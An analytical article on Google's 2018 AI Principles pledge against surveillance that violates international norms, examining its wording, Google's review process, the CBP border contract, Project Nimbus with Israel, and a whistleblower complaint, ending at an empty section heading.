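# Google's 2018 pledge against AI surveillance that violates international norms, and its removal in 2025

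## What Google promised in 2018 and who decided what it meant

Google's AI Principles are its public statement of how it will and will not develop artificial intelligence. The first version, published in June 2018, ended with a list of four kinds of application the company would not pursue. The third, the surveillance clause, ruled out "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Critics later judged several government contracts against the clause. One was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google deleted the clause in February 2025.

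### Project Maven and the post of June 2018

The principles grew out of an internal dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage. Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, which concealed its part in the project, according to The Intercept (2020). In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* put the number at more than 4,000. Some employees then resigned. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported dozens of resignations, while AI News, citing Gizmodo, reported about a dozen. The lower figure is safer because it is traced to a named report. About a week before the principles appeared, Google told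 its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019.

The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, worked on the new rules with other senior executives, as 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* recounted, and Pichai hoped they would stand the test of time. Pichai published them on Google's blog on 7 June 2018. Seven objectives came first, on matters such as social benefit, unfair bias, safety and privacy. Pichai called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Then came the applications Google would not pursue:

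1. Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where the risk of harm was material, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. The surveillance clause: "Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms."
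4. Anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. His examples did not include intelligence work, so the third item was the main guide to Google's position on it.

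### The clause, phrase by phrase

Google introduced the list with the words "we will not design or deploy AI in the following application areas". Both verbs describe things that Google does itself, such as building a system that picks faces out of a crowd or running it for a police force. They fit less well when a customer rents Google's computers to train and run its own model, since the customer could fairly claim to have designed and deployed it. Storage and networking may fall outside the list because they are not AI, though the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 complained in *Google*, its analysis of the principles, that Google had not defined AI.

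"Gather or use information" is the widest phrase in the clause. It covers cameras and also software that analyzes footage someone else recorded, so Google could not have excused an analysis tool by saying that the customer supplied the data. ARTICLE 19 still found a gap, because companies collect a great deal of data that is not "for surveillance." Police and intelligence agencies then demand access to it, often under laws that oblige the company to cooperate.

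Google did not define "surveillance." The clause did not distinguish mass surveillance from targeted surveillance, or surveillance by a state from surveillance by an employer. Its wording was in one respect stricter than that of the weapons item, which applied only if injury was a technology's principal purpose or implementation. The surveillance clause had no such limit, so it could cover a tool with many uses if one of them was surveillance that violated international norms.

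The last phrase, "violating internationally accepted norms", qualifies "surveillance", so Google promised only to stay out of surveillance that breaks the norms and left itself free to build the rest. Some early readers missed this. 9to5Google's headline described a "ban on weapons & surveillance", and The Conversation, in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, reprinted the clause with a comma before "violating", so that it reads as if all surveillance broke the norms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, read the clause correctly. Its *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018) suggested that Google would do better to avoid building AI-assisted surveillance systems altogether.

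### Which norms?

Google did not say which norms it meant, and the word is ambiguous. A norm can be a standard that states have agreed they ought to meet, or it can be what most states do. In surveillance, the two differ widely. Bloomberg, in *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018), asked which norms Google would follow, noting that the Chinese government surveils its own citizens and that Barack Obama had allegedly approved the tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. Kelleher added that the United States was rewriting many international norms at the time. If "norms" means what most states do, the clause forbids very little that a major power does.

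If "internationally accepted norms" means agreed standards, at least three candidates were available in 2018. The oldest is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have ratified. It forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The word "unlawful" means that surveillance needs a basis in law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained in 1988 that "arbitrary" means even interference permitted by law must be reasonable in the particular circumstances. A supplier applying Article 17 would therefore have to check both the customer's law and what the customer did under it. Article 17 has the strongest claim of these candidates to international acceptance, but it gives little detail, and the United States has long maintained that the covenant does not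 bind it outside its own territory, where most foreign intelligence work takes place.

The UN resolutions on the right to privacy in the digital age set out some of the international norms on surveillance. The General Assembly adopted the first without a vote in December 2013, months after Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of surveillance by the United States and its allies. It called on states to review their surveillance laws and practices and to maintain independent oversight. Later resolutions added that any interference with privacy should satisfy the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. The resolutions are not legally binding, but governments agreed to them by consensus, which is close to what "internationally accepted" literally means. A supplier that followed them would ask whether an independent body supervises the customer and whether the programme collects more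 than its purpose requires.

The most demanding candidate for these international norms came from civil society. More than 400 organisations have signed the thirteen International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance, usually known as the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, according to EFF's *Necessary and Proportionate* (2025). The text carried by Reporters Without Borders starts from the premise that surveillance restricts a right, so a state can justify it only if it is prescribed by law, necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to that aim. The summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Surveillance and human rights principles are launched at 24th session* adds requirements including judicial authority, notification of people under surveillance, transparency and public oversight. The coalition behind the principles, which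 includes EFF, maintains that they only explain how existing human rights law applies. But most signatories are advocacy groups and individuals, and no government has to accept their reading. The principles also concern communications, so they fit a camera on a tower less well than a tapped cable.

The choice between these standards can decide a case. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts foreigners' emails in bulk, as a statute allows, with a minister's approval and without notifying anyone. This is unremarkable by the standard of state practice. Lawyers could argue either side under Article 17, and the answer under the UN resolutions would depend largely on how good the oversight was. The interception fails the Necessary and Proportionate Principles because no judge approved it and nobody was notified.

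EFF therefore asked Google to confirm that its norms included the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, and ARTICLE 19 asked for a "clear and precise reference" to the relevant international standards. Google provided neither, but came closest in its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), which listed outside sources that guided its reviewers: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Freedom House's annual ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's corruption index. The declaration has a privacy article much like Article 17. The other two rate countries, so reviewers could use them to assess the government requesting a surveillance system, but not to decide whether the system itself was acceptable.

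In December 2018 Google defended the loose wording of its principles, calling them "intentionally high-level to allow flexibility as technology and circumstances evolve". EFF conceded part of the point, writing that it is not at all settled how many of the key principles of international law apply to AI. A company that adopted a detailed code in 2018 might have found it obsolete a few years later. But the argument is weakest on surveillance, where a detailed code already existed and EFF was pointing to it. Flexibility is also less of a problem for outsiders if they can see how the company uses it, and EFF's first complaint was that Google had not committed to independent and transparent review.

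### Whether the rest of the text softened the ban

Google's seventh objective, on limiting harmful uses, listed four factors for judging a technology's likely uses: its primary purpose and how closely it was related to a harmful use, whether it was unique or generally available, the scale of its impact, and the nature of Google's involvement. That involvement could be supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom solutions.

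As written, these factors did not qualify the bans, because they belong to an objective and Google stated the bans "in addition to the above objectives". Only the first ban, on overall harm, contains a balancing test. The academics writing in The Conversation objected to such tests because a company may not violate some people's human rights to benefit others. That objection does not apply to the surveillance clause, which has no balancing test. If the surveillance violated the norms, the clause 

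prohibited a small generic tool as much as a large custom one. In practice, though, the fourth factor mattered a good deal. Whether Google merely supplied a general-purpose tool is very close to the question of whether it "designed or deployed" anything, and Google Cloud came to organise its review of customer deals around the same distinction.

By 2024, Google had softened the list further by adding a sentence beneath it: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." The sentence was not in Pichai's 2018 post, nor is it in a copy of the post that Google still had online in April 2024. Pichai had written only of a general "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The four bans appear without the sentence in Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the 2020 and 2021 reports and the *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). They appear with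 it in the *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) and in Google's *AI Principles*, a standalone document in circulation by May 2024. The earlier reports shorten the principles, so they are weak evidence of when Google added the sentence, and it may have been on Google's website before 2023.

### The reviewers

Google itself decided whether it had kept its commitments. Bloomberg had called the question of who would decide crucial. By December 2018 the company had set up three review groups: a central "responsible innovation" team, which made first assessments and included ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers; a group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company; and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. They had carried out more than 100 reviews. Any employee could request one, and the central team also searched planned research and customer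 deals for risky projects.

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes two committees at Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to businesses and governments. One examined the AI products that Cloud built. The other, made up of four senior executives who all had to agree, examined early-stage customer deals that used "custom AI solutions beyond our generally available products". Disputed cases could go to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of product, research and business executives. The committee that examined customer deals therefore would not review what a customer meant to do with a standard product, though Cloud might have reviewed the product itself.

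Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, compared the company's method to case law, with each decision available as a precedent for later ones. Case law is public, but Google published few of its decisions. Its reports for 2019 and 2020 present six examples, including speech synthesis, gender bias in translation and deepfake detection, but no government contracts. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced a group of outside advisers on 26 March 2019, but Google dissolved it on 4 April. After that, outside experts advised on particular products at Google's invitation. In 2022 Google moved the central team into its compliance office. By 2023 it was conducting more than 500 reviews a year, with "surveillance and/or biometrics" among the areas of particular focus.

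### Facial recognition and the border towers

Google's decision on facial recognition is the best evidence that the process could cost the company business. Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, announced it on 13 December 2018 near the end of a Google blog post mostly about diabetic eye disease in Asia. Google Cloud, he wrote, had chosen not to offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs (interfaces through which other companies' software can use the service) "before working through important technology and policy questions". He set no date for ending this postponement. Nor did he list the questions or say whether police and military buyers would face a ban, as IAPP's *Google's cloud business to stop selling general purpose facial recognition tech* pointed out. The word "stop" in that title is misleading, since by Google's account it had never made the technology generally available.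 Outside pressure played some part. The ACLU of Northern California noted that it and some 70 other organisations had raised concerns about governments' use of face recognition before the announcement.

Google did later release one narrow product, which recognises celebrities in professionally made film and video. Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Google hired to assess the human rights impact, warned that customers could repurpose it for surveillance. Google took that risk seriously. It restricted the product to vetted media companies, defined "celebrity" narrowly and barred customers from adding faces. But because it withheld the general facial recognition tool from everyone, Google didn't have to say what the norms were or judge any particular government. Google's policy page, *Our approach to facial recognition*, repeats that the technology should not serve surveillance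 "that violates internationally accepted norms", again without naming a norm. The page still included those words in July 2026, long after Google removed the clause itself.

In August 2020 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) accepted a proposal to use Google Cloud for projects of its innovation team, which was working on a "virtual wall" of sensors and towers along the Mexican border. A reseller, Thundercat Technology, sold the service. The Intercept reported the deal that October, based on documents obtained under freedom of information law by Tech Inquiry, a research group founded by the former Google scientist Jack Poulson. The statement of work listed language processing, translation and the "image camera" of Anduril, the defence company whose towers automatically spot people approaching the border. It was unclear to The Intercept how CBP meant to combine Google's software with the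 towers, and Google declined to comment.

Employees then put the question to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who replied that Google was "not working on any projects associated with immigration enforcement" along the Mexican border, according to a transcript that Google confirmed to Elias (2020), in *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian tells employees it isn't helping*. Kurian said the statement of work was a long list of programmes CBP might be testing, and that CBP had assured Google it was not testing Google's products for those purposes. *Google defends CBP work after employees question contract* (De Vynck, 2020) reported the same defence. The documents therefore establish a contract and a written intention but not that a system was working, and Kurian's denial relies on CBP's assurance.

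Neither side settled whether the surveillance clause applied. More than 1,000 employees had argued in a 2019 petition that CBP was in grave violation of international human rights law "by any interpretation". That charge was about the agency's conduct as a whole, but the clause concerns the surveillance itself, and most states watch their borders. Kurian disputed the facts and did not argue that the towers met any norm. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the Maven protests, asked what being "subject to a principle" could mean when neither workers nor the public could see the review.

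Later documents made the denial harder to accept as a description of Google's role. CBP planned to add automatic detection of people and vehicles to older towers in Arizona, with up to 100 cameras at six sites. *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (The Intercept, 2025) found that the plan relied on Google's cloud. IBM and a smaller firm, Equitus, would supply the detection software, while Google's servers would host the Equitus tool and store the video data. By then Google had deleted the clause. Jim Kelly, an executive of its public-sector arm, answered that Google Cloud was "not on the contract" and that customers could buy its standard computing and storage for their own use, much as they might use a mobile network. This is the general-purpose defence from the 2018 factors, and if "design or deploy" is read narrowly, it would also have been a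 defence under the clause. The Intercept replied that the system needs a constant connection to Google's infrastructure, so Google could easily prevent CBP from using it. Whether a cloud supplier can cut off a government in this way depends on the contract it has signed.

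## The Project Nimbus contract and the limits it put on Google

Israel drew up the Project Nimbus contract so that its cloud suppliers could not cut off its government. Google and Amazon Web Services beat Microsoft, Oracle and IBM to win the tender in April 2021, NDTV reported. The government announced in May that it had signed with them, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021). The $1.2 billion contract initially runs for seven years. The two companies agreed to build data centres in Israel so that government data would stay there, under Israeli law. Until the centres were ready, the companies would serve Israel from Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany, according to Data Center Dynamics.

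KQED noted that Pichai has described Nimbus as a request for proposals from Israel's finance ministry. That is accurate, but the ministry was buying for the rest of the state. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reported that requirement and named the defence ministry and the military as customers. The Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet) is also a customer. In October 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) still described Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers.

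### What Google sells under the contract

Almost nothing about the product was public until The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) described training materials from a web portal for Nimbus users. Google was offering Israel the full range of its cloud machine-learning tools. These included Cloud Vision, a ready-made model that labels images and detects faces, and AutoML, which lets a customer train a model on its own data. The materials also covered object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which purports to read emotion from pictures, speech and writing.

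Such tools are relevant to a surveillance pledge because cameras record far more than people can watch. One Google worker told The Intercept that Vision was "so useful for surveillance" because AI can search footage for particular people as humans cannot. In 2021 the Washington Post had already reported on Blue Wolf, a secret Israeli military programme that monitored Palestinians with facial recognition on smartphones and cameras. Nothing in the training materials connected Google to it.

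Google did keep one restriction on Vision, which could detect a face in a picture but could not identify the person. This fits the company's 2018 decision to withhold general facial recognition. AutoML weakened the restriction because Israel could, in The Intercept's judgment, use it to train models for virtually any purpose. A customer could also download the finished model and run it offline. Liz O'Sullivan, head of the AI auditing firm Parity, said body cameras or phones could then become surveillance machines without Google's knowledge. In one webinar, an audience member asked whether Nimbus could tell if someone was lying. Research has discredited this kind of lie detection, but Google's staff answered that it was possible in principle, given the right data.

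The surveillance clause applies differently to these two products. Google designed Vision, even if it did so for general use. With AutoML, the customer designs and deploys the model, so Google could argue that it had done neither. One employee told The Intercept that the company read its principles so narrowly that they did not apply to customers who bought its cloud services. The training materials establish which tools were available, but not how Israel used them. Most were standard materials that Google gives to other cloud customers.

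### What Google's staff foresaw

In January 2021, before Google won the tender, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants prepared a risk assessment for executives. They wrote that Google's cloud "could be used for, or linked to, the facilitation of human rights violations", gave Israeli activity in the West Bank as an example, and listed damage to Google's reputation as a consequence. The New York Times reported the assessment in December 2024, in an article Deccan Herald reprinted as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* later gave a fuller account.

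The assessors then explained why Google would struggle to prevent this. It would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. It could not restrict the types of services and information that the government, including the defence ministry and the Israeli Security Agency, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not violate the law that applied to them.

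That last term matters most for the surveillance clause, because the clause's standard was internationally accepted norms, while the contract's was Israeli law. Surveillance can be lawful and still be "arbitrary" under Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The contract would therefore have allowed a surveillance programme that complied with Israeli law but violated international norms, even though Google's pledge ruled it out.

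Google's staff wrote a second report after the company won the contract. They noted that Israel could extend it to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". Google would therefore have to keep to the terms through changes of government, wars and new generations of AI, few of which could be anticipated in the 2021 assessment.

Google expected revenue that was large for its cloud division but trivial for the company as a whole. The Intercept reported an estimate of $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, but that covered everything a data centre in Israel might earn, including sales to banks and to the drug maker Teva. The documents in the Deccan Herald article contain a narrower forecast of $1.26 billion over seven years, or $180 million a year on average, which is less than 0.1 per cent of Google's 2021 sales. Google expected the defence ministry to be its biggest Nimbus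 customer, providing $525 million, or about two-fifths of the total. It expected another $208 million from the rest of central government.

### The consultants' advice

Google had hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), the nonprofit that also assessed its celebrity recognition tool, to examine the deal. BSR advised Google to withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military, to carry out due diligence on whether customers used the services as intended, and to write the AI Principles into the contract.

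The advice about the contract addressed a basic weakness of the pledge. Google's principles describe its own conduct, so publishing them gives the company no rights against a customer. If Israel had accepted them as contract terms, surveillance that violated international norms would have breached the contract, and Google would have had grounds to object. The pledge covered only that kind of surveillance, so the Deccan Herald article overstates it in reporting that the principles would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for surveillance at all.

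Israel did not add the principles to the contract. Google did not withhold its AI from the military, although it had done so in other countries. By 2022 the full set of tools was available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. The contract let the government choose its services, so The Intercept doubted that Google could have followed the advice. But Google received the advice before it had made any commitment, and could have declined to bid on those terms. The January report also recommended that the company secure "additional assurances" against human rights violations. It is unclear whether Israel gave any. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally, knowing these risks.

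### Which rules bind Israel?

Google has publicly answered that Israeli ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Its acceptable use policy, the part of a cloud contract that lists what the customer may not do, forbids violating "the legal rights of others". Google's standard terms also forbid "invasive" purposes and uses that can cause death or serious harm. If those rules bound Israel as published, they could partly substitute for the missing AI Principles, because unlawful surveillance violates somebody's legal rights.

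The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* challenged this with three documents, the strongest of which is a 63-page overview of the contract that Israel published on its procurement site. According to the overview, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" govern what Israel buys, and the government may "make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. The finance ministry refused to release the adjusted terms because they are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they differ from the standard ones.

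The second document is a December 2020 email in which Google lawyer Edward du Boulay told executives that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He added that Israel could impose changes unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted use. The email is good evidence of what Google expected, but du Boulay wrote it before the bid. The third document excludes "'permitted use' rules", but it concerns an online marketplace that Google hosts for other companies' software, so it does not settle what applies to Google's own products.

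Accounts conflict on whether Google can stop the service. In May 2021 reporters asked Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the finance ministry, whether the suppliers could shut it down. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," Ganz replied, as reported by Data Center Dynamics, citing the Times of Israel. He added that they could not deny service to particular government bodies either. But according to the documents behind the Deccan Herald article, the government told Google that it had the right to suspend customers who violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy.

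These accounts are partly compatible. Google's second internal report indicates that Israel agreed to the acceptable use policy, so the company's public statement probably has some basis. But Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" of Israel violating the policy, because they thought it was aimed at things like sexual imagery and computer viruses, and a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". They also noted that where Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading most favourable to the customer would prevail. Israel could therefore have accepted the policy while its own terms overrode it on anything important. Google might likewise have had a right to suspend an agency whose account was spreading a virus, though even that is hard to reconcile with Ganz's second answer.

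### The controls reported in October 2025

In October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to +972's article, republished by The Wire, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use violates their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A supplier that cut Israel off would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The finance ministry concluded that Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. According to a government memo written some months after the signing, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms to those of the contract.

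This is the best available evidence on suspension, because a final contract is more reliable than an official's remark to reporters or Google's internal notes on what Israel had told it. Most likely, any right to suspend that Google obtained either was very narrow or did not survive into the final text. Neither side has published the contract or the adjusted terms, so this cannot be confirmed. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and repeated that "nothing has changed". The finance ministry said the insinuation that Israel compels companies to break the law was baseless. It also said that both suppliers had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", which leaves open whether they had given up the right to suspend.

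The investigation also described a secret signal. If a court orders a cloud company to hand over Israel's data and forbids it to tell Israel, the contract reportedly requires the company to pay Israel a sum based on the dialling code of the country concerned. The payment is due within 24 hours and would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If identifying the country would reveal too much, the company pays 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials recognised that their demands "might collide" with American law. Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong". Neither company answered when asked if it had ever used the code.

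A foreign prosecutor who requested data might discover misuse that Google could not see. Google's files show that it expected to obstruct such inquiries. According to the January 2021 report, Google would reject, appeal and resist foreign governments' requests for access. In the second report, Google staff warned that the company would sometimes need Israeli approval before responding to law enforcement, which "could cause us to breach international legal orders".

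### What Microsoft could do

Microsoft, which had lost the Nimbus tender, faced an accusation of mass surveillance in August 2025, when the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using the company's Azure cloud to store phone calls intercepted from civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review under the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibited this type of use. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

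Google could probably have carried out an inquiry like Microsoft's after a leak. Microsoft had no special view of what its customer was doing, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. Its investigators reviewed Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents, not the customer's files, and found evidence of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services. Google must have billing records too, so "very limited visibility" would not have prevented such an inquiry. It might have been harder for Google, though, because under the Nimbus arrangements a team of Israeli employees with security clearances receives information from the state that they cannot share with the rest of the company.

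The main difference between Microsoft's contract and Nimbus is how easily the supplier can cut off service. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* reports that Microsoft could easily terminate unilaterally because it had sold its services under a standard commercial agreement outside Nimbus and the disputed data was on servers abroad. Nimbus keeps the data in Israel, sends disputes to arbitration and penalises a supplier that withdraws. Google could still have switched off a service, but under the reported terms that would have breached its contract, and the cost of a breach is not publicly known. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft in 2021 partly because they were willing to accept such controls. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the intercepted calls from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's.

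Microsoft's terms were also simpler to apply. They barred "mass surveillance of civilians", so the company could act without deciding which international norms counted.

### "Not directed at" military work

Since the protests began, Google has defended Nimbus by repeating that the contract is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified work, or at military work related to weapons or intelligence. Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, gave employees a version of this defense in October 2024 when one asked how the company kept Nimbus consistent with the AI Principles.

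The evidence supports part of this defence. According to Google's internal reports, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the defence ministry and Shin Bet, while classified work goes into a separate contract code-named "Natrolite". Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in that contract. Globes also reported that the military was still far from moving its operations to Nimbus and relied largely on Microsoft. This seems to conflict with the Israeli security sources cited in The Wire, who said the army had made extensive use of infrastructure set up through Nimbus, but the two reports could be describing different systems.

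The defence is misleading, however, about who the customers are. Google expected $525 million from the defence ministry, so the ministry is not an incidental customer. TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* reported that the ministry had its own "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google Cloud, and that Google had negotiated a deeper partnership with it during the war in Gaza. The New Arab noted that the contract for that expansion was an unsigned draft, though a Google employee had written on it that signatures would happen offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal". Google also sells Nimbus services to the state-owned weapons maker Israel Aerospace Industries. Under the terms described in the procurement overview, Israel can use anything in the catalogue for intelligence work without permission. The phrase "directed at" describes Google's intentions, but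 Israel may use the services for other purposes.

The defence also doesn't address the surveillance clause. That clause would have covered a database of civilians' photographs or movements, even one that was unclassified and unconnected to any weapon, if the surveillance violated international norms.

### Due diligence without visibility

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Google says it follows, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually working to find, prevent and report harm linked to their products. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, read parts of the internal report and concluded that Google could not do this under the contract. Admitting that the company would be unable to screen periodically "flies against the whole idea of due diligence", said Castellanos-Jankiewicz, whose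 remarks also appear in the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*.

That title is slightly exaggerated. Google carried out the first step well by commissioning an assessment that identified the customers, the place and the obstacles to oversight. It fell short on the next step, acting on the findings, and then accepted terms that made later steps very difficult. Privacy is a fair reason for a cloud company not to read its customers' files, but Microsoft's review showed that a company can learn a good deal without reading them.

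The Guiding Principles are voluntary, and under international law binding human rights obligations fall on states rather than companies. But the lawyers who spoke to The Intercept thought Google's knowledge of the risks might expose it to liability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz said a court would ask whether Google "knew or should have known" that its software was enabling atrocities. Andreas Schüller, of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, argued that a company must react as the risk of misuse grows, and that ignorance makes its position worse. These opinions concern a hypothetical case, and there is essentially no precedent for holding a software supplier complicit in a military's crimes. American courts have also narrowed the statute under which foreign victims might sue.

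The contract terms show that Google would have had trouble detecting whether Israel used its products for surveillance that violated international norms and, on the reported terms, could not have stopped such use without breaching the contract. They do not prove that such use occurred. OECD's *Project Nimbus* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI harms, classed the deal as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because the article it assessed documented no confirmed harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has pressed Google for answers since late 2024, accepted in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that conclusive public evidence had not emerged for all the companies, but it called waiting for such proof "willful blindness". That criticism of Google is fair, because the company was warned in advance and then agreed to terms that removed much of its ability to find out.

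It also means that the supplier is unlikely to provide proof. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarised a Guardian investigation of November 2026, in which leaked documents and military sources described how Amazon's facial recognition was used on photographs of Palestinians. Amazon responded that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. The report did not mention Google or say whether the work fell under Nimbus, but the evidence came from the customer's side, as it had in Microsoft's case.

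## Reported surveillance uses and the employee protests

The most specific allegation that Google broke the surveillance clause came from a former employee, who filed a confidential complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025 and enclosed internal documents. The Washington Post made the complaint public in February 2026 in *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges*.

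### A support request about drone footage

In July 2024 Google's cloud division received a support request from someone using an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) email address. The customer was running aerial video through Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and wanted it to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably. A bug sometimes made the analysis fail. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages the customer said the problem had gone away on its own.

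The name on the request matches that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm. The complaint alleges that CloudEx is an IDF contractor, and the firm did sponsor a 2024 conference called "IT for IDF". Neither CloudEx nor the military answered the Post's questions. The first message also went to a second Google employee who, according to The Jerusalem Post, allegedly worked on the IDF's cloud account. It is unclear whether the customer's account came under Project Nimbus, as a contractor could have bought Gemini on ordinary commercial terms.

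Google had promised not to "design or deploy" AI for the banned applications. It designed Gemini and ran it on its own servers, but the customer chose to use the model on aerial video, so the words fit that application less well. Google's staff then tried to make that use work better, however, which goes further than selling a standard product. Google has read its promise more narrowly. In 2022 a spokesperson told Defense One that the principles applied only to "custom AI work", according to The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024). That would exclude help with an off-the-shelf model. But the list of banned applications doesn't contain the word "custom", and Google's involvement, though slight, was probably enough to count as designing or deploying.

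The facts plainly meet the next element, "gather or use information". Gemini was analysing video, and it makes no difference who filmed it.

Whether the analysis was "for surveillance" depends on where the footage came from. Finding soldiers and vehicles from the air is surveillance in the ordinary military sense, and it resembles the work on Project Maven that led Google to write the principles. The documents, as reported, do not show the source of the footage. It could have been a live feed over Gaza, an old recording or a sample clip that a contractor was using to test a product.

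The largest gap concerns "violating internationally accepted norms". The complaint ties the request to Israel's operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence. Even proof of that link would not be enough, because the laws of war allow an army to watch its enemy. The Hague Regulations of 1907 expressly permit measures to obtain information about the enemy, and the objects named in the request were mostly military. Showing a breach would require evidence about the people in the footage and what happened to them, for instance that the military used the system to track civilians or pick them out for detention without a proper legal basis. No such evidence is public. The complaint shows that Google helped a customer with apparent military ties to analyse aerial footage, but it does not establish that Google broke the clause.

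Google's reply mostly does not address these questions. A spokesperson said the company had not violated its principles because the account spent "less than a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. The clause sets no minimum level of use. However, the small bill suggests a trial rather than a system that monitored Gaza continuously.

Even a small bill can pay for a fair amount of analysis. The Post noted that Google's separate video service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At those rates, $200 a month would cover about 39 hours of footage. This is only a rough guide because Gemini has its own prices, and the military may have had other accounts.

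The spokesperson also said that staff had given "standard, help desk information" and no further technical assistance. This claim is relevant to the clause because it concerns whether Google designed or deployed anything. The internal tests are some evidence against it, although testing is a normal part of handling a bug report.

The complaint argues that Google misled investors and regulators by contradicting policies it had included in federal filings. It could not ask the SEC to enforce the AI Principles themselves, because the agency has no power to do so. The approach is ingenious because securities law penalises false statements to investors, even though a published pledge gives outsiders no contractual rights. It is also difficult, because American courts have often treated general statements about corporate ethics as too vague to mislead anybody, and Google never defined the "norms".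 The company could also argue that an account worth a few hundred dollars did not matter to its shareholders. Anyone can file a complaint with the SEC, which does not have to investigate and declined to comment on this one.

The former employee told the Post that Google's ethics review was "robust" for their own projects, but "when it came to Israel and Gaza, the opposite was true". The support request suggests one way this could happen, since a question about a standard product, sent after the sale, would probably never have reached Google Cloud's committee for customer deals.

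### More AI for the defence ministry

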